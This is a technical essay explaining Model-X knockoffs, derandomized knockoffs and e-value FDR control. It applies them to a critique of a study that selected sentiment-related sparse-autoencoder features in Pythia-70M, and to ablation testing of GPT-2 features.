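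If the variables are independent, fresh draws from the same distributions will do. If they are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, the knockoffs for an observation $x$ are a random draw from

$$\mathcal N\big(x - D\Sigma^{-1}x,\;\; 2D - D\Sigma^{-1}D\big), \qquad D = \text{diag}(s)$$

The entries of $s$ can't be negative, and they must be small enough that $2\Sigma - D$ has no negative eigenvalues, since otherwise the required covariance matrix could not exist.

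Take two variables with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Here $s = (1, 1)$ is allowed, and the formula gives

$$\tilde x_1 = -\tfrac13 x_1 + \tfrac23 x_2 + z, \qquad \tilde x_2 = \tfrac23 x_1 - \tfrac13 x_2 + z$$

where $z$ is Gaussian noise with variance $2/3$, the same draw in both equations. The correlation of $\tilde x_1$ with $x_1$ is $-\tfrac13 + \tfrac23 \times 0.5 = 0$. Its correlation with $x_2$ is $-\tfrac13 \times 0.5 + \tfrac23 = 0.5$, the same as that of $x_1$. The knockoff has thus inherited the relation to the other variable and lost the relation to its own original.

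For other distributions, Candès and colleagues give a general recipe that draws the knockoffs one at a time, each from the distribution of its original given all the other variables and the knockoffs already drawn. This recipe is exact but often hard to compute. In practice they match only the means and covariances, which is exact for Gaussian variables and approximate for others.

### Coin flips and a threshold

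The next step scores each variable and its knockoff. A common choice is to fit the lasso to all $2p$ columns and define the knockoff statistic as

$$W_j = |\hat b_j| - |\tilde b_j|$$

where $\hat b_j$ is the coefficient of variable $j$ and $\tilde b_j$ that of its knockoff. A random forest's importance scores would also do, as would a Bayesian model built on mistaken prior beliefs. The one requirement is that swapping a variable with its knockoff must flip the sign of $W_j$ and leave the other statistics alone.

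This requirement makes the signs of the null statistics behave like fair coin flips. Suppose variable $j$ is null and we swap its column with that of its knockoff. By the swap condition, the distribution of the columns stays the same. Their relation to the outcome also stays the same, because neither the null variable nor its knockoff adds information about the outcome beyond what the other variables provide. So the data have the same distribution before and after the swap. But the swap turns $W_j$ into $-W_j$, so both signs must be equally likely. The same argument works for any set of null variables at once, so their signs are independent of one another and of the sizes $|W_j|$.

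For any threshold $t$, then, about as many null variables have $W_j \ge t$ as have $W_j \le -t$. A researcher can't count the first group, since it is mixed with relevant variables. Counting every statistic at or below $-t$ gives a slight overestimate. Let $N_+(t)$ be the number of statistics at or above $t$, and $N_-(t)$ the number at or below $-t$. The knockoff+ rule adds one to $N_-(t)$ for safety and takes as its threshold $T$ the smallest positive $t$ at which the estimated share of false discoveries is acceptable:

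$$\frac{1 + N_-(t)}{N_+(t)} \le q$$

It selects every variable with $W_j \ge T$, or none if no threshold qualifies.

Suppose twelve variables have the statistics 5.1, 4.4, 3.9, 3.2, 2.8, −2.5, 2.1, 1.9, 1.6, 1.4, 1.1 and −0.9, and $q$ is 0.2.

| Threshold $t$ | $W_j \ge t$ | $W_j \le -t$ | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 4 | 0 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2.8 | 5 | 0 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 1 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
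| 2.1 | 6 | 1 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| 1.6 | 8 | 1 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 1 | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 3/10 = 0.30 |

The ratio meets the target at 2.8 and again at 1.1. The rule uses the lower threshold and selects ten variables. If the statistic of 1.1 had been −1.1, the rule would have used 2.8 and selected five. If the largest statistic had been −5.1, no threshold would have qualified and the rule would have selected no variables.

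To see why this controls the FDR, let $V^+$ be the number of null variables with $W_j \ge T$ and $V^-$ the number with $W_j \le -T$. The false share of the list is $V^+$ divided by the number of selections. By the definition of $T$, this is at most

$$q \cdot \frac{V^+}{1 + V^-}$$

so it is enough to show that the fraction averages at most 1. For a fixed threshold with $m$ null variables beyond it on either side, $V^+$ is the number of heads in $m$ fair flips and $V^-$ the number of tails. The average then works out at exactly $1 - 2^{-m}$. The actual threshold depends on the data, but Barber and Candès show that the inequality still holds. If we raise the threshold from zero and stop at the first value that qualifies, the decision to stop uses only the number of positive and negative signs still beyond the threshold, and not which variables they belong to. The fraction doesn't grow on average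 along the way.

One of their simulations had 3,000 observations and 1,000 nearly uncorrelated variables, 30 of them relevant. With a target FDR of 20 percent, knockoff+ found 62 percent of the relevant variables at an actual FDR of 15 percent. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the standard way to control the FDR from a list of p-values, found 49 percent. It has no general guarantee of controlling the FDR when variables are correlated. A corrected version has that guarantee but found only 19 percent.

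Candès and colleagues also describe a more direct method, the conditional randomization test. For each variable, the researcher draws many synthetic replacements from its distribution given the others, refits the model each time, and computes a p-value from how often the replacement looks at least as important as the original. In a simulation with 600 variables, this test found somewhat more of the relevant variables than knockoffs did, but it took about three years of computing time instead of six hours.

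### At least 1/q selections, or none

The numerator in the knockoff+ rule is at least 1, so the ratio can be $q$ or less only if at least $1/q$ variables pass the threshold. The rule therefore selects either nothing or at least 5 variables at $q = 0.2$, 10 at $q = 0.1$ and 20 at $q = 0.05$.

This is a serious limitation when only a few candidates are relevant. Suppose six of several hundred candidates are relevant, all six have larger statistics than any null variable, and the target FDR is 0.1. The rule requires four more positive statistics before the first negative one. These must come from null variables, so the chance is about $(1/2)^4$, or 6 percent. Otherwise, the researcher gets an empty list, even though the six relevant variables ranked above all the others. When a list does appear, at least 40 percent of its entries are false. The FDR is still well below 0.1 because an empty list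 counts as having no false discoveries.

The original knockoff rule leaves out the added one, which removes the minimum but weakens the guarantee. It controls the expected value of $V/(R + 1/q)$ instead of $V/R$, where $V$ is the number of false selections and $R$ is the total number of selections. The two ratios are close when many variables are selected but can differ a lot when few are. In a simulation with strongly correlated variables, where both rules typically selected fewer than five, Barber and Candès measured an FDR of 26.7 percent for the original rule against a target of 20 percent.

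### When the assumed distribution is wrong

Model-X knockoffs are only as good as the researcher's knowledge of how the variables are distributed. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, worked out how much an error costs. For each variable, they define $\widehat{KL}_j$ as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. It compares the data as observed with the same data after variable $j$ and its knockoff have changed places. With perfect knockoffs the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. With imperfect ones, a large value means that the data give away which column is the original. They prove that knockoff+ satisfies

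$$\text{FDR} \le \min_{\epsilon \ge 0}\left\{ q\,e^{\epsilon} + P\Big(\max_{j\ \text{null}} \widehat{KL}_j > \epsilon\Big)\right\}$$

If every null variable has a value below 0.1, a 10 percent target becomes about 11 percent. If the values can reach 0.7, the FDR may be twice the target.

These values are sums over the observations, so small errors add up. Suppose that the assumed distribution misjudges the relative odds of any two values of a variable, given the others, by a factor of at most $e^\delta$. Barber and colleagues show that with probability at least $1 - 1/p$ all the $\widehat{KL}_j$ are then below

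$$\frac{n\delta^2}{2} + 2\delta\sqrt{n \log p}$$

For 512 features, 1,000 labelled texts and a target FDR of 0.1, an error of 0.1 percent in the odds ($\delta = 0.001$) gives an FDR of at most about 0.12. The bound rises to about 0.51, which is too high to be useful, if the error is 1 percent, or if the error stays at 0.1 percent but the number of texts grows to 100,000. Collecting more labelled data therefore weakens the guarantee unless the model of the features also improves.

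The bound holds for every choice of $W$, including one designed to exploit flaws in the knockoffs. Barber and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound, so no guarantee that covers all selection methods can be much better. They expect ordinary statistics to do better than the bound, since a lasso coefficient measures a variable's relation to the outcome and is not designed to detect knockoffs.

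Simulations partly support this. Candès and colleagues generated knockoffs for 1,500 Gaussian variables from only 800 observations, using estimated covariance matrices of varying quality. One estimate was off by nearly 50 percent and gave almost the same results as the true matrix. With much worse estimates, the method mainly lost power, and the FDR stayed within the 10 percent target. But all these errors pulled the estimate towards the observed sample, which tends to make knockoffs too similar to the originals and the selection conservative. Barber and colleagues cite other simulations, with heavy-tailed variables, in which knockoffs that matched only the means and covariances failed to control the FDR.

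That warning applies to SAE features, which a Gaussian model fits poorly because they are zero on most tokens and occasionally large. However, estimating their distribution requires only unlabelled text, which is easy to obtain. For Gaussian variables with few direct dependencies, Barber and colleagues show that the FDR stays close to its target if there is enough unlabelled data, which means many times more than the labelled data. *ARK* (2023) connects robustness to the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another, and suggests that robustness may be a fairly general property of the method.

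### Knockoffs that resemble their originals

Correct knockoffs can still be useless if they are too similar to the original variables. The limit on $s$ makes this unavoidable when variables are highly correlated. For two variables with a correlation $\rho$ above 0.5, the largest possible value is $s = 2(1 - \rho)$ for both, which leaves each with a correlation of $2\rho - 1$ with its own knockoff. The genes *H3F3A* and *EIF5B*, whose correlation is 0.974, would each have a correlation of 0.948 with their knockoffs. The lasso could then hardly distinguish a gene from its knockoff, so $W$ would be near zero even if the gene mattered strongly.

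The simplest construction makes this worse by using the same $s_j$ for every variable. That shared value can be at most twice the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, so a single pair of near-duplicates makes every knockoff almost identical to its original. Barber and Candès also give a construction that lets $s_j differ between variables and minimizes the average correlation between originals and knockoffs. This mostly limits the problem to the variables that are hard to separate, but it takes too much computation when there are very many variables. Candès and colleagues therefore divide the variables into blocks and solve the minimization approximately within each.

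*One-at-a-time knockoffs* (2025) drops the requirement that the knockoffs have the right correlations among themselves. The researcher can then generate them one by one and has more freedom in choosing them.

When two variables are nearly identical, no knockoff construction can reliably tell which one matters, so it is more realistic to ask whether the pair does. Candès and colleagues did this in a study of Crohn's disease with 377,749 genetic variants and 4,913 people. They grouped correlated variants into clusters and tested one representative of each. Using a random fifth of the people, they chose the variant in each cluster most strongly associated with the disease. Because this choice had already used those people's disease status, treating them like the rest in the later test would have broken the swap condition. The analysis made twice as many discoveries as the original study of the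 same data, but each discovery was a region of the genome rather than a single variant.

*The knockoff filter for FDR control in group-sparse and multitask regression* (2016) extends the filter to select groups of variables. A selected group is a false discovery if all of its coefficients are zero, and the FDR is the expected share of such groups among those selected. A group with one relevant variable and nine null ones is therefore a correct discovery. As with cluster stability selection, the result does not show which member of the group is relevant.

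### Averaging over many random copies

Knockoffs are random draws, so two people who analyze the same data with the same settings can select different variables. In the example with twelve statistics, changing the sign of one statistic reduced the selection from ten variables to none.

Ren and Barber (2022), in *Derandomized knockoffs*, measured this on a larger HIV dataset of 1,840 samples and 219 mutations, with resistance to the drug lopinavir as the outcome. They ran the filter 50 times, changing only the random knockoffs. Many mutations appeared on the list of selected mutations in some runs but not in others, and the length of the list also varied a good deal.

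Ren, Wei and Candès (2020) proposed an earlier remedy in *Derandomizing Knockoffs*. They draw $M$ sets of knockoffs, run a selection with each, and keep the variables selected in at least a fraction $\eta$ of the runs, usually one half. Each run goes through the statistics in decreasing order of $|W_j|$ and selects the variables with positive $W_j$ until it reaches the $v$-th negative one. In the example with twelve statistics, $v = 1$ would select the first five variables and $v = 2$ would select ten. Fair coin flips produce on average $v$ heads before the $v$-th tail, so each run selects at most $v$ null variables on average.

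The bound for the combined list takes one more step. If $\Pi_j$ is the selection frequency of variable $j$, Markov's inequality gives

$$E(V) = \sum_{j\ \text{null}} P(\Pi_j \ge \eta) \le \sum_{j\ \text{null}} \frac{E(\Pi_j)}{\eta} \le \frac{v}{\eta}$$

With $v = 1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, the expected number of false selections is at most 2. With 31 draws, it is at most 1 if null variables are never more likely to have a higher selection frequency than a lower one, which was the pattern in the simulations.

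Repeating the knockoff draw resembles stability selection, but every run uses all the data and only the synthetic copies change. A high selection frequency therefore shows that a selection doesn't depend on a lucky draw of knockoffs, but not that the variable would also be selected from other data. The knockoff bound limits selections that are truly null, whereas Shah and Samworth's limits selections that are rare on half-samples. The knockoff bound holds only if the knockoffs have the right distribution, and repeating the draw doesn't correct a wrong distribution because every draw has the same flaw. In a simulation with 200 observations and 100 variables, Ren and colleagues found far more relevant variables than stability selection did. They attribute the difference to stability selection's use of half the data at a time and its cautious threshold.

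Their method controls the PFER, and they could not extend the proof to the FDR. Ren and Barber managed this by giving each run a different weight. For every run they compute

$$e_j = p \cdot \frac{\mathbf 1\{W_j \ge T\}}{1 + \#\{k : W_k \le -T\}}$$

which is zero for a variable that the run does not select. For the others it is larger when fewer knockoffs have won by a wide margin. These numbers are a relaxed form of what statisticians call e-values, which are never negative and average at most 1 when the tested variable is null. Here, the expected values of all null variables add up to at most $p$. Averaging over any number of runs preserves this property, however strongly the runs depend on one another. The final list consists of the $k$ variables with the largest averages, where $k$ is the largest number for which all of them are at least $p/(\alpha k)$. Its FDR is at most $\alpha$.

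With the twelve statistics above, the threshold is 1.1 and the ten selected variables each get $12/2 = 6$. At $\alpha = 0.2$, a list of ten requires $12/(0.2 \times 10) = 6$, so one run gives the same list as knockoff+. If a second run selects nothing, the averages drop to 3, which is enough only for a list of at least 20. With only twelve variables, the final list is empty. Ren and Barber reduce this risk by using a stricter target within each run, usually $\alpha/2$, and by giving some weight to the strongest variables even in runs that would otherwise select nothing. The final list must still have at least $1/\alpha$ entries or be empty, because no average can exceed $p$.

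When the procedure used 100 sets of knockoffs per analysis, nearly every HIV mutation was selected either almost always or almost never across 50 repetitions. The procedure made fewer selections on average than the ordinary filter, but comparison with a database of known resistance mutations suggested that the ordinary filter's extra selections included more false ones. In simulations, the procedure lost some power when the effects were weak.

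### Testing differences and groups of differences

Researchers sometimes want to compare coefficients, for example to test whether two treatments have different effects. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate in Transformational Sparsity* (2021) introduced Split Knockoffs for this purpose. If $\beta$ holds the coefficients, each null hypothesis is that an entry of $D\beta$ is zero, where $D$ is a matrix the researcher chooses (unrelated to the $D$ in the Gaussian construction). If $D$ is the identity matrix, these are the ordinary hypotheses about single coefficients. A row of $D$ with a 1, a −1 and zeros elsewhere gives the null hypothesis that two coefficients are equal.

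Two coefficients are rarely exactly equal in practice, so almost any reported difference could count as true. *Split Knockoffs for Multiple Comparisons* (2023) therefore also controls the rate at which researchers report the wrong coefficient as the larger one.

*Split Group Knockoffs*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, combines such transformations with groups and is motivated by the analysis of large language models. For example, each of several models could have a coefficient for every exam subject, with all the differences between models in one subject forming a group. Selecting a group would mean that the models differ in that subject. *Split Group Knockoffs* proves control of the FDR at the group level. In an audit of model behavior, it found that disagreement between models was concentrated in subjects that demand more complex reasoning and understanding of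 meaning. The candidates in that audit came from comparing whole models, so it did not have to handle features produced by a training run.

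## Knockoffs applied to sentiment features in Pythia-70M

Enkhbayar used the knockoff filter to look for features that track sentiment in Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million parameters. He ran a pretrained SAE with 32,768 features on the model's layer 3 activations for 4,096 sentences from SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative.

That is too few sentences to estimate how 32,768 features vary together, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. This choice did not use the labels, so it is not double dipping. Enkhbayar then gave each feature a Gaussian knockoff, with the same $s$ for all, and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to all 1,024 columns. With a target FDR of 10 percent, the knockoff+ threshold for the statistic $W$ was 0.158, and 129 features reached it.

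Enkhbayar concludes that about 25 percent of these highly active features carry information about sentiment and that the other 75 percent are noise or spurious correlations. The 25 percent claim is plausible, but the claim about the rest does not follow, and several of the supporting figures are weaker evidence than they appear.

### Signal and noise in the 512 statistics

The best evidence of real signal is that selected features far outnumber those at or below −0.158. With 129 selections, the threshold rule allows at most 11 features at or below −0.158, because $(1 + 11)/129$ is 0.093 and $(1 + 12)/129$ is just over 0.1. If the knockoffs are good, null features are equally likely to fall on either side, so a split of 129 to at most 11 is far too uneven to be chance.

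Enkhbayar puts more weight on the distance between the two groups. The selected features have an average $W$ of 0.363, and the others have an average absolute value of 0.067, a ratio of 5.40. Cohen's $d$, the difference between the group means divided by the typical spread within the groups, is 1.79. But $W$ determined the groups, so they were bound to differ. If we draw 512 numbers from a bell curve centered on zero and call the 129 largest "selected", their average will be about twice the average absolute value of the rest, and Cohen's $d$ will be about 2.7, higher than in the study. Enkhbayar describes a ratio of 2 to 3 as the usual threshold for a meaningful result, and pure noise reaches the bottom of that range. The ratio of 5.40 is higher than a bell curve would give, but a few very large values can also produce it.

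The classifier's accuracy of 77.4 percent is also hard to interpret. Enkhbayar measured it on the classifier's training sentences. In addition, the classifier used only the selected features according to a figure caption, but all 512 features and their knockoffs according to the main text. The discrepancy matters because a model with many columns can fit noise. If the labels were coin flips and the columns were irrelevant, ordinary least squares would get about 72 percent of 4,096 training labels right with 1,024 columns and about 57 percent with 129.

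A strong penalty would reduce this overfitting, but the penalty was probably weak. In the published formula, a coefficient can differ from zero only if the feature's average absolute value is above 1. The top-ranked feature's average is 0.195, so the formula would set its coefficient to zero, even if the features were rescaled to a variance of 1. Enkhbayar probably followed the convention in common software, which sums the loss over the sentences instead of averaging it and so makes the penalty 4,096 times weaker relative to the loss. This is an inference from the formula and the reported results.

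The 383 features (75 percent) that missed the threshold may still include relevant ones, and the study's counts suggest that they do. Of the 512 statistics, 332 were positive, so at most 180 were negative. By the same symmetry, no more than about 180 of the positive values should come from null features. That leaves at least 150 or so relevant features, or about 30 percent of the candidates. If 90 percent of the selected features are relevant, the filter found only about 116 of them. This estimate is rough and assumes good knockoffs.

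Enkhbayar also describes features with strongly negative statistics (the lowest is −0.445) as misleading, because their knockoffs seem to provide "more useful signal". But about half of the null features with a nonzero $W$ should be negative, so a negative value does not identify a special kind of feature.

Enkhbayar also suggests that a researcher could report that at most 10 percent of the 129 discoveries are false. This claim would be too strong even with perfect knockoffs, because the FDR is an average and doesn't limit the share of false discoveries in a single list.

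### Gaussian copies of features that are often zero

The 10 percent target depends on using the right distribution for the features, but requires no assumptions about how the label depends on them. Enkhbayar acknowledges in the abstract that the study uses a Gaussian surrogate, but later overstates the guarantee by claiming that it holds for any underlying distribution and doesn't require normality.

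The features are clearly not Gaussian. Neuronpedia's *1-res-sm* page describes an SAE from the same release, trained on layer 1, as using ReLU, so its inactive features are exactly zero. In Enkhbayar's results, the feature with the third-highest $W$ is active on only 5.2 percent of the sentences and zero on the rest. Its Gaussian knockoff is practically never exactly zero and can be negative, so the two columns are easy to tell apart, which violates the swap condition. The robustness bound from Barber and colleagues gives no useful guarantee here, because if a null feature has exact zeros and its knockoff does not, the likelihood ratio in the bound is infinite and the bound only limits the FDR to 100 percent.

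There is some reason to think the actual error is much smaller. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs*, proved that Gaussian knockoffs can control the FDR for some non-Gaussian variables as the dataset grows. Their proof covers statistics that depend only on means and covariances, such as the difference between a variable's correlation with the outcome and its knockoff's. Such a correlation adds up small contributions from many observations, so it is approximately Gaussian even if the variable isn't. Gaussian knockoffs have the right covariances, which is enough to make a null variable's $W$ roughly symmetric around zero. In a test on HIV mutations, which are either present or absent, the FDR was near or below the 20 percent target in almost all cases.

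The result does not extend directly to the Pythia study. It requires, among other things, that the number of clearly relevant variables grows with the dataset, and its main theorem on correlations assumes the variables are independent. It covers statistics such as ordinary least-squares coefficients, but not L1 logistic regression coefficients. Fan and colleagues conjecture that statistics that depend on higher moments, such as skewness, need knockoffs that match those moments too. The true FDR of Enkhbayar's procedure could therefore be close to 10 percent or well above it.

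### How different the copies were

Enkhbayar does not report the value of $s$, which sets how far the knockoffs differ from their originals. The published formula sets $s$ to twice the smallest eigenvalue of the estimated covariance matrix, with a maximum of 0.95. Enkhbayar added 0.002 to every feature's variance to keep the calculation stable, so the smallest eigenvalue is at least 0.002 and $s$ was between 0.004 and 0.95. For a feature with a variance of 1, the correlation with its knockoff could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.996.

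Because all 512 features share one $s$, a single pair of features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99 would limit $s$ to about 0.02. Such pairs are plausible in this dictionary, which is wider relative to its input than Enkhbayar states. The paper gives an expansion factor of 8, but a configuration file on Hugging Face for another SAE on the same layer lists 512 activation dimensions, and the dictionary's 32,768 features are 64 times that number. Five of the ten highest-ranked features are also each active on between 65.8 and 67.3 percent of sentences. They may be responding to the same sentences, although similar rates don't prove it.

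The selections, however, suggest that $s$ was probably not at the very bottom of its range. If every knockoff had been almost identical to its original, the regression would often have given the larger coefficient to the knockoff by chance, and a split of 129 to at most 11 would be surprising. This inference assumes that the originals did not get larger coefficients for some other reason, such as their different distribution.

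A small $s$ would be another reason relevant features might be missing from the list. On GPT-2 small, *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* reports that knockoffs with a Gaussian fit recovered none of 89 candidates.

### A label predictor among 512 candidates

If the knockoffs had been good, selection would be evidence that a feature helps predict the sentiment label given the other 511 candidates. That evidence would apply only to this SAE and this set of candidates. The initial screen removed 32,256 features, and a selected feature might be null if the test included them.

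Enkhbayar goes further and calls the selected features genuine computational patterns, but concedes elsewhere that the method does not establish causal importance. The test relates features to labels people gave the sentences and never uses Pythia's output.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, examine a related gap in methods that do use the model's output. Ordinary prompts show how the output varies along the directions in which activations naturally vary, but ablation or steering can push the activations in other directions. Two models could therefore give identical outputs on every observed prompt and still respond differently to the same ablation. Guo and colleagues prove that no statistic computed from those prompts could tell the two models apart, and they name Enkhbayar's study among those that control selection errors but don't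 test the effect of an intervention.

In one example, Google's Gemma 2 completes the phrase "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A measure of statistical importance ranked one feature first, but removing it barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. The example was chosen after the results were known, so it shows only that the importance ranking can fail to match the effect of removing a feature. Broader evidence comes from ablations of single features in four pairs of models and SAEs. Among ablations that had any effect, predictions from the model's gradients got the direction right in 91 to 97 percent of cases. Predictions from a regression on the feature's activation did so in only 17 to 35 percent, which is worse than guessing.

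### Earlier knockoffs in neural networks

Enkhbayar describes the paper as the first to use Model-X knockoffs in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. In the related work section, he makes the broader claim that it is "the first application to interpretability", which is wrong.

Lu, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *DeepPINK*, combined knockoffs with neural networks seven years earlier to make the networks more interpretable. Their candidates were a network's inputs, such as gene measurements. An ordinary network given all the inputs and knockoffs often had almost no power, so they added a first layer in which each input competes with its knockoff. In one simulation with 1,000 observations, 200 variables and a nonlinear outcome, the ordinary network found none of the relevant variables and DeepPINK found all of them. Enkhbayar cites this work,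 but as an extension of knockoffs to deep learning. A 2020 survey, *Interpretability and Explainability*, already had a section on knockoff features.

Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, treated model interpretation as a multiple testing problem. They replaced parts of an input with uninformative alternatives and tested whether the prediction changed more than expected. One of their two methods provably controls the FDR but was too slow for large applications. They applied their approach to vision and language models.

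Both studies tested inputs, but knockoffs had also been applied to a network's internal units before Enkhbayar. In *SCOP*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2020) shrank image networks by removing redundant filters, the units that detect patterns in an image. They generated knockoff images, ran them through the trained network, and used the resulting activations as approximate knockoffs of the real ones. Each filter's real and knockoff activations then competed for a share of the next layer's input, and the researchers removed the filters whose real activations had the weakest share. For one network, this cut 57.8 percent of the parameters and lowered accuracy by 0.01 percent. Their goal was compression, so they chose how many filters to remove instead of controlling the FDR.

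The closest precedent is *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2023). Xu and colleagues trained networks to turn images into learned concepts, such as the width of a digit, and used knockoffs to select the concepts that help predict the image's class. They learned the concepts on one part of the data and selected among them on another, so the candidates were fixed before the test.

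Xu and colleagues also tested the procedure where they knew the right answer, which the Pythia study did not do. They took concepts learned from photographs of faces and created artificial labels that depended on only a few of them. Over 10 trials, the knockoff filter kept the FDR below its 10 percent target, while L1 logistic regression without knockoffs exceeded the target in most settings. They used Gaussian knockoffs only for concepts that their training method had pushed towards a Gaussian distribution. For the others, they trained a network to generate the knockoffs.

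With real labels, the filter selected more than 80 percent of the concepts. When the task was to recognize colored digits, the selected concepts included color and brightness. Xu and colleagues call these false positives, but note that almost every learned concept depends on the label to some extent. A concept that mostly encodes color may also contain a little information about shape, and so not be null. They reduced the number of selections by adding a training penalty that favors concepts with no role in predicting the label. The share of selected features therefore depends on how the features were learned and on how much data there is to detect weak effects, so we can't treat Enkhbayar's 25 percent as a fixed property of SAEs or this 80 percent as a fixed property of image concepts.

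Enkhbayar may well have been the first to apply Model-X knockoffs to SAE features in a language model, but this is narrower than the original claim to be first.

### A stronger repeat

The most useful addition would be a test with known nulls, like the one by Xu and colleagues. A researcher could keep the real activations of the 512 features, create artificial labels from 30 of them, and run the whole procedure several hundred times. The other 482 features would be null but still correlated with the relevant ones, as in the real data. The average share of false selections would show how much the Gaussian approximation matters, and the share of the 30 found would measure the method's power. Shuffling the real labels would be easier but less demanding, because it would leave no relevant features for the null ones to be correlated with.

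Better knockoffs would also help. *SelectPFN* (2026) lists deep knockoffs, made by a neural network, as the option for non-Gaussian variables. The researcher could also let $s$ differ between features, report its values, and test near-duplicates as groups. A simpler check would be to repeat the analysis with a statistic that Fan and colleagues' theory covers and see whether the list changes.

Enkhbayar used a single random seed, so nobody knows how many of the 129 features would be selected again with another draw of knockoffs. A repeat of the experiment should combine many draws with the derandomized method and report how much the lists from individual draws overlap. *GRIP2* (2026) measures this overlap with the Jaccard similarity, the number of variables that two lists share divided by the number that appear on either.

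The accuracy of a classifier built on the selected features should be measured on new sentences. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses a suitable design for SAEs on two larger Pythia models, with 160 and 410 million parameters. It trains the SAE on 60 percent of the text, scores the features on another 20 percent, and tests the consequences on the remaining 20 percent. It also compares each feature with control features that are active about equally often. In the sentiment study, such controls would show whether the selected features do better than others that are active about as often.

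## Testing features by removing them from the model

An ablation removes a feature to test whether the model's output changes. The sentiment study made no ablations or other changes inside Pythia. Enkhbayar accepts that such interventions are evidence of a feature's importance, but objects that they do not solve the multiple testing problem. Khera (2026) combines ablation with FDR control in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, a poster at ICML's Hypothesis Testing Workshop.

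Khera worked with GPT-2 small and a task called indirect object identification (IOI). *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task* gives the example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Three attributes describe such a prompt: the repeated name, the other name, and which of them comes first. Earlier researchers had mapped the parts of GPT-2 that solve the task, so it is fairly clear what a relevant feature should respond to. In Khera's test, a feature is null if removing it does not harm GPT-2's performance on this task.

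### Betting that a feature matters

Khera measures the evidence against each null hypothesis with an e-value. In *False discovery rate control with e-values*, Wang and Ramdas (2020) define an e-value as a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can be read as the payoff of a bet that costs 1 and makes no profit on average if the feature is null, so a large payoff is evidence that the feature matters.

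An e-process is a running version of such a bet. The researcher can stop it at any moment, for any reason based on the results so far, and the expected payoff under the null is still at most 1. A simple example, which need not match Khera's construction, starts with 1 and goes through the prompts one by one. If removing the feature lowers the score of the correct name, we multiply the current amount by 1.6. Otherwise we multiply it by 0.4. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the score falls with a probability of at most one half on each prompt, whatever happened on earlier ones. The average multiplier is then at most

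$$0.5 \times 1.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 1$$

so the amount does not grow on average. If the score falls on 24 of the first 30 prompts, the amount is $1.6^{24} \times 0.4^{6}$, or about 325.

This freedom to stop is useful because each ablation requires another run of the model. An ordinary p-value becomes misleading if the researcher checks it after every prompt and stops as soon as it is small enough. However, the e-value gives weaker evidence from the same results. One divided by an e-value is a valid p-value, which here would be 0.003, while an ordinary test of 24 out of 30, with the number of prompts fixed in advance, would give 0.0007. Wang and Ramdas acknowledge that p-values often give more powerful tests when their assumptions hold.

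Weak effects take many more prompts to detect. If removal lowers the score on only 60 percent of prompts, the bet above usually loses money. A smaller bet, with multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8, would gain about 2 percent per prompt and need roughly 280 prompts to reach 300.

The definition of harm also matters. A language model always gives the same scores for the same prompt, so removing any active feature is likely to change them at least slightly, and a null hypothesis of exactly no change would be false for almost every feature. The example avoids this problem by testing whether harm is more common than no harm, but it ignores the size of the harm. A feature would still pass the test if removing it lowered the score by a negligible amount on most prompts.

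### From 89 bets to one list

Khera tested 89 candidate features and then chose among them with the e-BH procedure, which Wang and Ramdas designed as a counterpart to the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for p-values. With $K$ candidates and a target FDR of $\alpha$, the researcher sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th e-value satisfies

$$e_{(k)} \ge \frac{K}{k\,\alpha}$$

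The list consists of the $k$ features with the largest e-values. Derandomized knockoffs use the same rule in their last step.

The proof is short. If the list contains $R$ features, each of them has an e-value of at least $K/(\alpha R)$, which rearranges to $1/R \le \alpha e_j / K$. Each null feature on the list adds $1/R$ to the false share, so

$$\frac{V}{R} \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{K} \sum_{j\ \text{null}} e_j$$

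where $V$ is the number of null features on the list. Each e-value in the sum has an expected value of at most 1, and there are at most $K$ of them. The expected false share, which is the FDR, is therefore at most $\alpha$.

The e-values in this argument don't have to be independent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms are related. This suits ablation, where a researcher usually removes all the candidates from the same model on the same prompts, and an unusually fragile prompt can affect many results at once. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that a researcher can also stop early, at a time that depends on the data, apply e-BH to the e-processes as they stand, and still control the FDR.

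With 89 candidates and $\alpha = 0.05$, a feature selected alone must have an e-value of at least 1,780. If six features are selected, each must have an e-value of at least $89/(6 \times 0.05)$, or about 297. The procedure selected six features in GPT-2, so all six had e-values of at least 297 and the seventh-largest e-value was below 254.

### Six discoveries against none

Five of the six features have published interpretations that fit the task. This is encouraging, but how much it means depends on how many of the other 83 candidates also have such interpretations. If most of the 89 candidates were about names and repetition, five out of six would be unremarkable.

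Khera also ran the procedure on a synthetic task with a known answer. It made no false discoveries with any of ten random seeds, and it recovered features in proportion to their effect size. Ten runs are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. If one run in twenty produced an entirely false list, ten runs without an error would still happen about 60 percent of the time. The link between recovery and effect size suggests that some of the other 83 features in GPT-2 may also matter, but too little to reach the threshold with the available prompts.

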